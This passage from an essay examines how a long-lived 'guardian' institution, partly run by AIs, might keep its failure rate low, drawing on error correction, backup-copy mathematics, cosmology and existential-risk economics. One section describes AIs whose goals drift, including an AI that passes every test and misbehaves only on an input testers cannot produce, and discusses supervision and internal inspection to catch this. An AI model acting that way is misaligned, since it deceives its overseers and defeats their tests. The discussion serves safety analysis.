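Because the failure rate falls exponentially with the size of the bundle, the size needs to grow only as the logarithm of the number of operations. Von Neumann's example was a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating once every five microseconds. To run for about eight hours between errors, it would need bundles of 14,000 wires. By the same formula, roughly doubling the hardware, to bundles of about 30,000 wires, would let it run about a trillion times longer, for a billion years, with a 1% chance of an error.

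Finnveden and colleagues rely on this result. In their version, the institution splits a calculation into parts, performs each part several times on different hardware, and passes on the most common answer. The corrected version of a calculation with w operations takes a number of operations proportional to w log w. Researchers have since used voting at every step to get language models through a million-step task without an error.

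Von Neumann thought the bundles were too large for the technology of his day, and he offered the logarithmic rule for long-running memories only as a plausible guess. His proofs assumed that each part fails with a constant probability, regardless of its inputs and history, which he called "an unrealistic assumption". A part might fail more often with certain inputs, or as its surroundings change.

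### Machines that remember indefinitely

Later researchers turned some of these guesses into theorems, especially about memory. Taylor's *Reliable Information Storage in Memories Designed from Unreliable Components* (1968) is an early example. *A Simple Three-Dimensional Real-Time Reliable Cellular Array* (Gács and Reif, 1988) reports that Taylor could store K bits in a number of unreliable parts proportional to K, for a time that grows as a power of K. Kuznetsov later made the storage time grow exponentially with K. But these designs, like von Neumann's, need complicated wiring that fits into three-dimensional space only if the wires get longer as the machine grows, and longer wires fail more often.

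A cellular automaton is a grid of simple identical machines, called cells. It avoids long wires because each cell updates its state using only the states of its neighbours. Suppose that the cells all start at 0 or all start at 1, and that each has a small chance of making an error at every step. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the starting state could still be determined from the grid after any length of time. *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (Gács, 2023) recounts that for some years they considered the conjecture that every such noisy grid eventually loses all trace of its starting state.

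A rule that has each cell copy the majority of its neighbourhood fails on a line of cells. Eventually, chance errors produce a large island of wrong cells. Cells inside the island have only wrong neighbours, so they stay wrong. The island's two ends move at random, and new islands appear faster than old ones vanish. On a flat grid where each cell copies the majority of itself and its four nearest neighbours, a square island shrinks only if noise disturbs it.

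In 1974, Andrei Toom found a rule that works on a two-dimensional grid. Each cell takes the majority state among itself and its northern and eastern neighbours. In an island of wrong cells, the cell at the north-east corner has correct neighbours to the north and east, so it becomes correct and exposes the next cells to correction. The island shrinks at a steady speed however large it is.

Reif and Gács used one of Toom's rules to build a three-dimensional machine that can run any computation. The machine repeats each cell of the original computer across a whole layer, and the layer's size grows roughly as the square of the logarithm of the computation's length.

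The machines seem to work at much higher error rates than these proofs allow. Gács and Reif first proved that their design works if each cell errs less than once in 10²⁸ steps, a bound they called "ridiculously small". Piotr Berman soon raised it to one in 10 million. In simulations, Toom's rule kept its memory at error rates up to about 5%. *Peierls bounds from random Toom contours* (2025) raised the proven bound for Toom's original rule from about 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 12,000.

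In *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization*, Gács solved the harder problem of a single line of cells. His cells form blocks that each act as one larger, more reliable cell, and those larger cells form blocks in turn, without end. If a cell errs with probability ε, a block errs with probability roughly ε², so an error rate of one in a million becomes one in a trillion at the next level. The proof shows that the line can store information indefinitely if ε is small enough, but it does not give a number for the threshold.

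These theorems' guarantees hold indefinitely only on an infinite grid. Gács notes that every finite noisy grid eventually loses its stored information, although the time this takes can grow faster than any power of the number of cells. A guardian with a fixed number of parts, each with a fixed error rate, would therefore have a failure rate that never fell below some positive minimum, as in the argument about the perpetual safety machine. The guardian could avoid this limit by continuing to grow.

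The theorems also require errors to be temporary. An error may change a cell's state, but not the rule the cell follows. Gács could not make his blocks safe if they stored their program as ordinary data, because errors could replace it with another program that looked legitimate to neighbouring blocks. He compared this damage to viruses and cancer. To prevent it, he built the program into every cell, much like the unchangeable core that one of Ellen's readers proposed.

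### How many copies a permanent guardian needs

Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, worked out how fast the number of copies has to grow. Suppose each copy has a probability μ of being lost in any period, independently of the others, and the survivors replace the lost copies before the next period begins. With N(t) copies in period t, the chance of losing all of them is μ to the power of N(t). If the number of copies stays constant, the hazard rate does too, and the guardian eventually fails.

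Now let N(t) be the logarithm of t to some base a. The hazard rate is then

μ^(log_a t) = t^(log_a μ) = t^(−b), where b = log_a(1/μ).

The sum of these rates is finite exactly when b is greater than 1, that is, when a is less than 1/μ. Logarithmic growth therefore gives a chance of lasting forever if it is fast enough.

For example, suppose that each copy has a 10% chance of being lost in any century, and that there are 2 + 2 log₁₀ t copies in century t. The chance of losing them all in that century is 0.01/t², which gives the guardian about a 98% chance of lasting forever.

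| Age | Copies | Chance of losing all of them that century |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 2 | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 years | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 million years | 10 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 billion years | 16 | 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| 1 trillion years | 22 | 1 in 10²² |

Between tenfold increases in its age, the guardian can round the number of copies up, which only lowers the risk. If it added one copy instead of two for each tenfold increase, the hazard rate would be 0.01/t, which falls too slowly for the guardian to have any chance of lasting forever.

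The guardian also does not need all its protection at the start. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could first make itself stable for a few decades, then use that time to prepare to stay stable for a few centuries.

Sandberg and Armstrong also considered a risk to each copy that falls by itself as a power of time, such as k/t^α. They wrote that if α is less than 1, the number of copies still has to grow logarithmically. This is too pessimistic if the guardian replaces lost copies every period. With N copies, the chance of losing all of them in period t is k^N/t^(αN). The sum of these chances over all periods is finite whenever N is greater than 1/α, so a fixed number of copies is enough.

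If a single copy's risk of failure starts at 1% per century and falls in inverse proportion to the square root of time, it has almost no chance of lasting a billion years. Three such copies have a combined risk per century of one in a million divided by t^1.5, where t is time in centuries, and a 99.9997% chance of lasting forever. Two copies are not quite enough to have any chance of lasting forever, because their combined risk falls only as 1/t.

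Sandberg and Armstrong reached their answer by measuring time with a clock that ticks each time a fixed amount of risk has built up. As the risk falls, the ticks get further apart. In their formula, lost copies are replaced once per tick, so repairs become less frequent and extra copies are needed to make up for the delay.

The theorem requires the number of copies to grow only as the logarithm of time. Physics allows much faster growth, up to the cube of time, a limit set by the speed of light. But the expansion of the universe will eventually stop the growth, and matter itself may one day become too unstable to store information, which Sandberg and Armstrong call "the ultimate common-mode risk".

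A common-mode risk is one that affects every copy in the same way. Sandberg and Armstrong expect such risks to matter more in practice than many separate accidents at once, and evidence from existing technologies is relevant to how much more. Suppose some shared cause also has a one-in-a-million chance per century of destroying every copy in the example that reaches 16 copies after a billion years. After 10,000 years, when there are six copies, the shared risk is as large as the risk of losing them all separately, and adding more copies hardly helps. Since the shared risk never falls, the guardian would almost certainly fail within a billion years.

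Partly shared risks do less damage. If half the copies always survive or fail together and the rest are independent, about 30 copies are as safe as 16 independent ones. The copying system also creates some shared risks, since it might fail to notice a missing copy or replace it with a faulty one. Sandberg and Armstrong propose keeping several independent copying systems, with others to check and replace them, and slowly increasing the number of copying systems too. They accept that this doesn't protect against shared outside dangers and that the checking arrangement could itself be flawed.

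### Bad conclusions from correct calculations

All of these methods protect stored bits and keep programs running correctly. Finnveden and colleagues point out that they do not protect against "unpredictable changes that arise from correct processing of data". If a guardian reads and accepts a mistaken argument for abandoning people, its hardware has worked correctly. Error correction would then preserve the new goal as reliably as the old one.

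If an AI kept its goals in a separate file that learning never changed, protecting the file would protect the goals. But people seem to store their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, all of which experience can change. If AIs are similar, learning about the world could sometimes change what they want. Even a written goal depends on concepts, and the AI's understanding of them may shift as it learns.

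Voting can remove random drift, because the other AIs outvote any one that goes wrong in its own way. But voting makes failure more likely if the same argument misleads most of them. For example, if an argument has a 60% chance of misleading each AI independently, a majority of 101 AIs will accept it about 98% of the time.

Finnveden and colleagues propose that the institution keep its original mind in storage and start a fresh copy whenever it faces an important or unfamiliar decision. This partly answers Ellen's objection that no stored copy can show how a network that has learned something new should act, because the institution could ask the original. But the original would have to learn enough about the new situation to judge it, and that learning might change its values too. The institution could therefore start several copies, tell them the facts in different orders and compare their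 answers. If the answer depended on the order, something other than the facts would be influencing it. Copies that had learned less would also supervise those that had learned more.

The institution would also test its AIs in simulated situations, including emergencies. However, an AI could behave well in every test and misbehave only when it saw an input the testers could not produce, such as the factors of a very large number. Finnveden and colleagues would put AIs under supervision whenever such an input appeared, and use tools to examine their internal workings. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to commit the resources could eventually build AIs that are transparent enough.

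If the copies still disagreed, a cautious institution could choose a safe but inferior option and keep its AIs away from whatever had caused the disagreement. At the extreme, it could stop all progress in philosophy, or in technology as well. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that with all these options an institution could, more likely than not, practically eliminate internal drift. This is much weaker than the claims about storage, because one can calculate the chance of a storage error from the number of copies, but nobody has a similar formula for how often a mind that keeps learning changes its goals.

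A guardian that stopped change would have less need to learn, and so a lower risk of goal drift, but it could also be less able to survive. If it stopped technological progress before it could travel to other solar systems, the ageing Sun could destroy it even if its goals stayed intact.

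## If the future is finite, a low enough failure rate is enough

The ageing Sun is one of several things that could leave a guardian with no one to protect. Ord's second route to existential security, a very low and steady risk, relies on the future being finite in this way. On this view, the cumulative hazard only has to stay small until then, so the convergence condition is the wrong test.

A guardian has at least a 90% chance of lasting if its cumulative hazard stays at or below 0.105, because e^(−0.105) is about 0.9. If the failure rate is constant, the highest acceptable rate per century is 0.105 divided by the number of centuries the guardian must last. That number is very uncertain, since the candidates for the end of usable time range from a billion years to 10¹⁰⁰ years.

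### When usable time could end

The nearest well-established candidate for an end date is the end of complex life on Earth, in one to two billion years. Finnveden and colleagues add that the Sun will swallow the planet in seven or eight billion years. Neither date limits a guardian that can move people to other solar systems, so a horizon of a billion years is appropriate only for a guardian that stays on Earth.

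Other stars will shine for much longer. *A Dying Universe*, a survey of the far future by the astrophysicists Fred Adams and Gregory Laughlin, estimates that galaxies run out of gas for new stars after about 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) years and that ordinary stellar evolution is over by about 10¹⁵. Energy stops being plentiful when star formation ends, but a careful guardian might last much longer by burning stored hydrogen slowly or by drawing energy from matter that falls into black holes.

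Proton decay may set the next limit. Many theories predict that protons, which every atom contains, eventually decay, although no experiment has detected this. Adams and Laughlin place proton decay between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ years from now, and no guardian made of atoms could survive it. They expect black holes to evaporate between 10⁶⁰ and 10¹⁰⁰ years, which would remove the last concentrated stores of energy.

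The physicist Freeman Dyson argued in 1979 that usable time need not end, because thinking beings could last forever on a finite store of energy by running ever more slowly and hibernating between periods of activity. His scheme requires surroundings that keep getting colder without limit. It fails if dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion of space, has a constant density, because the universe then never cools below a very low minimum temperature. If dark energy faded to exactly nothing, Dyson's scheme might work, and the convergence condition would be the right test again.

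### A universe that collapses

Recent measurements of dark energy suggest that the end could be much closer. Cosmologists have usually assumed that the density of dark energy never changes, in which case space expands forever. Since 2024, they have combined maps of galaxies from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona with observations of exploding stars and of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, and the results suggest that dark energy is weakening.

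Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025), in *The Lifespan of our Universe*, calculated what this could mean for the future. In their model, dark energy has two parts: the energy of a very light field, called an axion, and a negative constant. The expansion of the early universe held the field almost still, and it has only recently begun to roll towards lower energy. In units of the universe's total density today, the field contributes 2.33 and the constant −1.61, which add up to 0.72.

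As space expands, the matter and the energy of the field thin out, but the negative constant stays the same. Once the total density reaches zero, expansion stops and the universe starts to contract. With the best-fitting values this happens in about 11 billion years, when distances between galaxies are 69% greater than now. The collapse, or big crunch, takes another eight to nine billion years. The universe lasts 33.3 billion years in all, with about 20 billion still to come.

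The date is very uncertain even within the model. Using average values instead of the best-fitting ones gives a lifespan of 40.3 billion years. A constant of zero, which would mean no collapse at all, also fits the data. *Observable relics of the simple harmonic universe* (2019) fitted a different model with a negative constant to older data, and found lifespans averaging about 420 billion years, with none below about 130 billion.

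The case for a negative cosmological constant is weak too. Luu and colleagues fixed the axion's decay constant and found that their best fit with a negative cosmological constant beat their best fit with a positive one. Pookkillath, Shiu and Tsujikawa (2026), in *Axion quintessence with a negative cosmological constant*, let the decay constant vary and compared a model that allows a negative cosmological constant with one that sets it to zero. They calculated the ratio of the data's probability under the first model to its probability under the second, averaging over each model's possible settings. The ratio was 0.62 or 1.65, depending on how they treated the settings for which their calculation failed. Both values are close to 1, so the data hardly favour either model.

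*Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas, 2026) reports that, in a model with a different kind of field, 93.8% of the probability falls on versions in which the universe eventually collapses, though this figure does not indicate when. The percentage depends on which versions the analysis treated as equally likely before looking at the data. The best-fitting version never collapses, but it requires the field to have started almost perfectly balanced, about 10⁻⁴⁶ from the peak in natural units, for no known reason.

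These models matter for the horizon only if dark energy is changing, and the evidence for that has weakened. In 2025 the strongest combination of data favoured changing dark energy at 4.2 standard deviations. Recalibrating the supernovae in that combination cut this to 3.2. *Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026) then used the largest sample so far, 2,884 supernovae, and found 3.3 standard deviations. Constant dark energy would produce a result that extreme about once in a thousand tries. But a Bayesian comparison, which penalises the changing model for its extra flexibility, favoured changing dark energy only weakly. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) gives 2.7 standard deviations without supernovae and 3.2 with them.

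Cosmologists disagree about how to interpret the DESI result. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as "very convinced" by it. George Efstathiou of Cambridge told Schilling that the DESI team puts the odds of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, and that he is even more confident that the team's interpretation is wrong. Even if Heymans is right, dark energy could weaken and then settle at zero or above, so a collapse within tens of billions of years is possible but poorly supported.

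### What each horizon demands

The table gives the highest constant failure rate that leaves a 90% chance of lasting to each end point. It also covers guardians whose failure rate in century n is the first century's rate divided by n.

| End of usable time | Years from now | Highest constant rate per century | Highest first-century rate, if it then falls as 1/n | Chance of lasting at 1% divided by n |
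|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex life on Earth ends | 10⁹ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.63% | 85% |
| Big crunch, best fit of Luu and colleagues | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.54% | 82% |
| Star formation ends | 10¹⁴ | 10⁻¹³ | 0.37% | 75% |
| Protons decay, earliest date | 10³⁰ | 10⁻²⁹ | 0.16% | 52% |
| Last black holes evaporate | 10¹⁰⁰ | 10⁻⁹⁹ | 0.05% | 10% |

If the failure rate is constant, the acceptable rate is inversely proportional to how long the guardian must last. Lasting until the end of star formation instead of a billion years makes the task 100,000 times longer, so the acceptable rate is 100,000 times lower, at one failure in ten trillion centuries. It is not obvious that a rate this low is easier to achieve than one that keeps falling.

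If the failure rate falls as 1/n, the chance of survival depends much less on the horizon. With a rate of 1% in the first century, the guardian has an 85% chance of lasting a billion years and a 75% chance of lasting 10¹⁴ years, even though the sum of the rates diverges. For a 90% chance, the builders would have to lower the first century's rate to 0.63% for a billion years and 0.37% for 10¹⁴ years.

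The guardian can also stop improving after a tiny fraction of its life and still be likely to last. Suppose its failure rate is 1% in the first century and 1%/n² in the nth, until it reaches 1 in 100 million per century and stays there. It reaches that level after 100,000 years and has an 89% chance of lasting a billion years. To have the same chance of lasting until star formation ends, it would have to keep improving for about 32 million years, until its failure rate reached 1 in 10 trillion per century.

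Uncertainty about the end date favours planning for the longer horizon. A guardian with a constant failure rate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per century has a 90% chance of reaching the big crunch that Luu and colleagues describe. If the crunch never comes, the guardian's chance of lasting until star formation ends is practically zero. A builder who gave the crunch a 10% chance would therefore have only about a 9% chance of building a guardian that lasted as long as anyone needed it.

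### Hazards that no guardian can remove

Some risks do not depend on how well the guardian works. They add to its own failure rate, and if they alone used up the allowance of 0.105, no improvement to the guardian could give it a 90% chance of lasting. Physicists have studied one such risk, vacuum decay, in detail.

The Higgs field fills all of space and gives many particles their mass. Its energy is at a local minimum, but the Standard Model of particle physics suggests that the energy may be lower at a far larger value of the field. If so, the field could tunnel to the lower-energy state somewhere by chance, creating a bubble that expands at almost the speed of light. Atoms could not exist in their present form inside the bubble. The guardian could get almost no warning, and the bubble would soon engulf backup copies in neighbouring solar systems too.

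*Scale-invariant Instantons and the Complete Lifetime of the Standard Model* (Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz, 2017) puts the lifetime of the vacuum at 10¹⁶¹ years, with a 68% range of 10¹⁰² to 10³²¹ years and a 95% range of 10⁶⁵ to 10¹³⁸³ years. The ranges are so wide because the decay rate contains the factor e^(−S), where S is 8π²/3 divided by the absolute value of a number that describes how the Higgs field interacts with itself at very high energies. The paper calculates that number as −0.0138, so S is about 1,900, and a 10% change in S would change the decay rate by a factor of about 10⁸³. Most of the uncertainty comes from the mass of the top quark and the strength of the strong nuclear force.

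Even the short end of the 95% range is long enough for a guardian. The lifetime is the number of years after which a region that many light-years across would probably contain one bubble. As the guardian gets older, bubbles from a larger volume have had time to reach it, so in a universe that did not expand, the total risk would grow roughly as the fourth power of time. With a lifetime of 10⁶⁵ years, the chance of a bubble arriving within 10¹⁴ years would be about 1 in 10²⁰⁴. Accelerating expansion lowers the chance further, because bubbles that form far enough away never arrive.

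Newer work has not changed this much. *Revising the full one-loop gauge prefactor in electroweak vacuum stability* (2024) corrects one part of the calculation by 6%, which slightly shortens the calculated lifetime. Measurements of the top quark have become more consistent with a completely stable vacuum, one that never decays. In 2017 Andreassen and colleagues could exclude such a vacuum by about 2.5 standard deviations. According to *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026), complete stability requires a top quark mass below about 171.5 GeV (a unit of particle mass). The current world average is within about one standard deviation of that limit, though one other determination is 2.6 standard deviations above it. *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) also finds that present measurements cannot rule out stability.

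These lifetimes assume that no undiscovered particles or forces affect the Higgs field. Andreassen and colleagues warn that new physics at very high energies could let the vacuum decay by other routes, and that this leaves no sensible way to estimate a minimum lifetime. *The Lifetime of the Universe* argues that the vacuum should decay within about 10⁶⁰ years. If it lasted much longer, space would grow so vast that observers who arose from random fluctuations would outnumber ordinary ones, and people's orderly experiences would be atypical. The argument depends on the disputed assumption that people should expect to be typical observers. Even with a decay time of 10⁶⁰ years, the risk before star formation ends would be negligible.

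A bound on cosmic catastrophes would be more reassuring if it did not depend on any theory of particles. The Earth's survival for 4.5 billion years is poor evidence for such a bound, because nobody would be here to observe it if the planet had not survived. The cosmologist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom tried to get around this selection effect in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) by using the Earth's formation date. If catastrophes often wiped out whole regions of space, few regions would last long enough to form planets late, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed relatively late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes strike a given place less than once per billion years.

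*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that this works only for catastrophes that can strike a region before its planets form. Hostile robots that colonise space, one of the dangers Tegmark and Bostrom discuss, would more likely go to existing planets than wait for aeons where one might form. The Earth's late formation is therefore no evidence of a low rate for dangers of that kind. The objection is weaker for vacuum decay, since a region that has decayed can never form an ordinary planet.

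Even where the bound holds, it is too weak to show that a guardian could succeed. One catastrophe per billion years is a rate of 10⁻⁷ per century, which is ten times the rate allowed for the billion-year horizon and a million times the rate allowed for the end of star formation. If the background hazard were at the bound, even a perfect guardian would have a 37% chance of lasting a billion years. The true rate may be far lower, as the calculations for the Standard Model suggest, but we cannot establish that from the Earth's formation date.

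### Natural hazards that a guardian could escape

A guardian can do something about other natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates how large the total risk from nature could be, including causes nobody has thought of. *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been less than one in a million. At 1 in 87,000, it would have been 10%. The paper therefore concludes that the true rate is almost certainly below the first figure and probably below the second. The longer record of the whole genus *Homo* suggests a rate below 1 in 870,000 per year.

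This estimate also relies on survivors looking back at their own survival. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think the resulting bias is unlikely to affect their bounds, which are consistent with the extinction rates of other mammals and with how often mass extinctions have occurred.

A natural extinction rate of 1 in 870,000 per year is about 0.01% per century. That is low enough to ignore in planning the next few centuries, but if the rate stayed constant, extinction within a billion years would be practically certain. To have a 90% chance of lasting that long, a guardian would have to prevent all but about one in 11,000 natural extinctions, even if it never failed in any other way. To have the same chance of lasting until the end of star formation, it would have to prevent all but one in a billion.

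Finnveden and colleagues expect future technology to make it easy to detect and deflect asteroids. Settlements in several solar systems would also let humanity survive a disaster confined to one planet, such as a supervolcanic eruption. However, much of their case concerns an institution run by AIs, which need no crops and cannot catch biological diseases. A guardian must keep people alive as well as itself, which is harder. With enough separate settlements, the remaining natural risk would come mainly from events that could reach all of them, such as vacuum decay, one of the few that physicists have identified.

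### What cosmic expansion does to copies

If dark energy keeps its present strength, a spacecraft that leaves today can never reach a galaxy more than about 17 billion light-years away, even at almost the speed of light, because space expands too fast. The region within that distance makes up about 5% of the volume that telescopes can observe in principle, and galaxies are continually moving out of reach. In a little over 100 billion years, only the galaxies bound to ours by gravity will remain within reach. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, a bibliography on the far future of the universe, lists several studies of the island universes this leaves behind.

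A guardian on one of these islands has a limited amount of matter, so it cannot keep adding copies forever, as Sandberg and Armstrong's method requires. For a finite future, however, a fixed number is enough. With the same 10% risk to each copy per century as in the earlier example, eight copies give a 90% chance of lasting a billion years, 13 give the same chance of lasting 10¹⁴ years, and 99 give it for 10¹⁰⁰ years. A single galaxy has room for far more than 99 copies, so this limit hardly matters.

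Isolation is a more serious problem, because copies can't replace one another if they are out of reach. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a civilisation that only wanted to survive could stay in a few neighbouring solar systems, where messages take a few years to arrive. If it spread across many galaxies, the distant parts would have to keep to their original goals on their own. They could carry identical rules for settling differences if they met again.

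Adding islands can only partly make up for a high failure rate. An isolated guardian with a constant failure rate of 10⁻¹² per century has a 37% chance of lasting until star formation ends. With five such guardians, the chance that at least one lasts that long is about 90%. Reaching the same 90% would take about 50,000 islands at a failure rate of 10⁻¹¹ and about 6 × 10⁴³ at 10⁻¹⁰, which is far more than the number of galaxies anyone could reach. Even a guardian that survives protects only the people on its own island.

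Isolation also stops some failures from spreading. Once two islands are out of contact, a bubble of decayed vacuum that starts on one can never reach the other, and neither can a corrupted update or a persuasive bad argument. But the islands' guardians could still share any flaw that their common ancestor had before the separation. If dark energy weakens and the universe collapses, isolation no longer protects the islands, because the collapse destroys all of them at about the same time.

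### The guardian's own failure rate is the tighter limit

The guardian can have a total hazard of 0.105 before star formation ends, and known physics accounts for almost none of it. Vacuum decay contributes about 10⁻²⁰⁴, even at the short end of the 95% range. Physicists are much more likely than that to have made a mistake in the theory or the calculation, and the Earth's formation date does not rule out a background hazard large enough to matter. But there is no positive evidence for such a hazard, whereas a guardian would certainly have some failure rate of its own. Its builders would have to get the average down to about one in ten trillion per century. A big crunch would make this easier, because the guardian would have less time to fail.

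Physics becomes the tighter limit only if the guardian is meant to last much longer. If protons decay, a guardian made of atoms cannot last beyond 10⁴⁰ years, however reliable it is. After the last black holes evaporate, any guardian would have almost no energy left to run on.

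## Whether there is any reason to expect the risk to fall

A guardian needs an average failure rate of about one in ten trillion per century to have a 90% chance of lasting until star formation ends. Toby Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who believe figures like Ord's have little reason to expect the risk to fall far enough for humanity to have a long future. His argument is about the value of reducing existential risk now, but a permanent guardian needs the same kind of fall in risk, and a much larger one.

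### The size of the fall

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad begins with a constant risk r per century, which gives humanity (1 − r)/r more centuries on average. At 20% that is four centuries, and at 0.1% it is 999. He then adds a "time of perils", the astronomer Carl Sagan's phrase. The risk stays at 20% for some number of centuries, then drops permanently to a lower level.

If the perilous period lasts two centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth as much as 160 centuries of human life when the later risk is 0.01%, but only 1.6 centuries when it is 1%. If the period lasts fifty centuries, humanity has only a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving it, so the same cut is worth about a tenth of a century at any of the later risks Thorstad considers.

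The danger therefore has to end soon, and the later risk has to be very low. Even 0.01% per century, the lowest later risk in Thorstad's table, is far too high for a permanent guardian. At that rate, the guardian would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years and practically no chance of lasting a billion.

Thorstad has also worked through a billion-year example, in reply to Nick Bostrom. Bostrom had calculated that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is worth at least as much as saving a hundred million lives. Thorstad points out that nobody can raise the chance of surviving a billion years by 10⁻⁸ unless that chance ends up at 10⁻⁸ or more. With a constant risk r over ten million centuries, this requires

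(1 − r)^10,000,000 = 10⁻⁸,

so r is about 8 × ln 10 ÷ 10,000,000, or 1.84 × 10⁻⁶. Thorstad prints 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, which is slightly too low and would make the chance of survival about eleven times higher. The slip does not affect his argument. Starting from 20% per century, humanity would have to cut the risk about 109,000-fold to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years. For a 90% chance, the risk would have to be another 175 times lower.

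### Wisdom, space and superintelligence

People who think existential risk is high now usually blame powerful new technologies. Thorstad replies that future technologies will be more powerful still, so by the same reasoning the risk should rise. Anyone who expects it to fall needs a reason, and he examines three: wisdom, space settlement and economic growth.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power. Thorstad thinks this lacks detail and tries to supply some. If nations united, they would care about everyone's safety instead of only their own citizens'. But India and China each already have more than 15% of the world's people, so unity would make existential risk at most about seven times more important to them. Governments could also become more patient, but voters might reject one that was much more patient than they were. A guardian could have both virtues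 from the start, but having the right aims would not determine how often it fails to achieve them.

Space settlement protects people against natural disasters that strike a single planet. Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000, so removing all of it would barely change his estimate of the total risk. Thorstad doubts that a superintelligent machine in control of the Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". Settlements many light years apart would have more warning, but humanity will not have them for many millennia.

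Thorstad (2022) called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. In the later draft, he calls it "not well supported", which fits his arguments better because they mostly show that other people's reasons for believing it are weak.

Neither version assesses superintelligence. In a footnote to both, Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage existential risks. He says the argument depends on conceptual and empirical questions too difficult to address in a paper, but accepts that more rests on it if the other grounds for expecting lower risk fail. His papers therefore give no direct argument against a guardian, though they argue against several of the alternatives.

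Carl Shulman, a co-author of *AGI and Lock-in*, is much more optimistic. EA Forum's *Time of perils* quotes seven reasons he gives for expecting the risk to approach zero within a few centuries. Five are about civilisation becoming sturdier, through changes such as cheap detection of dangerous germs and local production that can regrow after a disaster. The other two are that aligned AI will block threats from misaligned AI, and that advanced technology will keep policies stable, for example through AI police systems that enforce a ban on wars of mass destruction for billions of years.

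The first five could give a guardian less to do and make its failure more survivable. The last two explain why the world would be safe under a reliable guardian, but give no reason to think that the guardian would stay reliable.

Shulman also expects the world to keep changing until it reaches some stable state. If each century brings a 1% chance of entering a permanently safe state and a 1% chance of catastrophe, humanity has an even chance of ending up safe, even though the risk stays constant until then. As with Hellman's "world beyond war", this works only if the world cannot leave the safe state.

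### Richer societies may buy more safety

Thorstad considers economic growth one of the best arguments for a time of perils. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety. Let A be the level of technology, which sets the most that society could consume, and let x be the share of this that it actually consumes. Consumption is then C = Ax, and the hazard rate is

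δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

where δ̄ is a constant, β is greater than α, α is positive and β is greater than 1. Better technology makes the world more dangerous, and giving up consumption makes it safer.

While society is poor, extra consumption is worth a great deal, so the planner gives up none of it for safety and the hazard rate rises with technology. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare, and they have more to lose in a catastrophe. Past some point the planner gives up a growing share of potential consumption, and the hazard rate falls. Economists call this kind of rise and fall a Kuznets curve.

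How fast the hazard rate falls depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more. When consumption is C, one more unit is worth C^(−γ). Under the best policy, the benefit of consuming slightly more equals the harm from the extra risk. For a small percentage rise in consumption, the benefit is proportional to C^(1−γ), and the harm is proportional to the hazard rate times the value of civilisation's future.

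If γ is above 1, the value of the future levels off, so the hazard rate falls in proportion to C^(1−γ). Consumption grows exponentially, so the rate falls exponentially and its integral is finite. At γ = 1, the value of the future keeps growing, and the hazard rate falls only as 1/t, too slowly for its integral to be finite. Below 1, the rate settles at a positive constant. Humanity therefore has a chance of lasting forever only if γ is above 1. The result holds even for a planner who discounts the future heavily.

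Trammell and Aschenbrenner use γ = 1.5, a central estimate from economic research. In their simulation, technology grows by 2% a year and the hazard rate is now about 0.1% a year. The hazard rate peaks around 2049 and eventually halves about every 170 years, which gives humanity about a 65% chance of surviving forever.

If technology stops improving for good, the hazard rate stays at some positive level, so a catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and repeating the century enough times would presumably end in catastrophe. In the newest version of their paper, from December 2025, they conclude that risk is typically lowest at a growth rate above zero.

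Slow growth is not enough either. If technology grows as a power of time, the exponent must be above 5 under the simulation's settings. The amount of matter a civilisation can reach grows at most as the cube of time, so it would also have to keep increasing consumption per kilogram forever.

Even for a finite future, the simulated mechanism lowers risk slowly. With these settings, a tenfold cut in the hazard rate requires a 100,000-fold improvement in technology. Reaching one in 100 million per century, the rate that gives a 90% chance of lasting a billion years, would take a little over 4,000 years of growth at 2% and would multiply potential consumption by about 10³⁶. Other settings would require less growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose α and β partly to make the curve easy to see, so the simulation shows that wealth can make survival possible but does not forecast how safe the world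 will get.

Thorstad objected to the 2020 version, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone. Aschenbrenner himself warned in that version that an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk rises steeply with the scale of the economy and the returns to research diminish quickly. Thorstad complained that consumption causes the risk in that model, whereas most people who worry about AI or engineered diseases blame technology. In the joint version, technology can raise the hazard rate directly, which answers this complaint.

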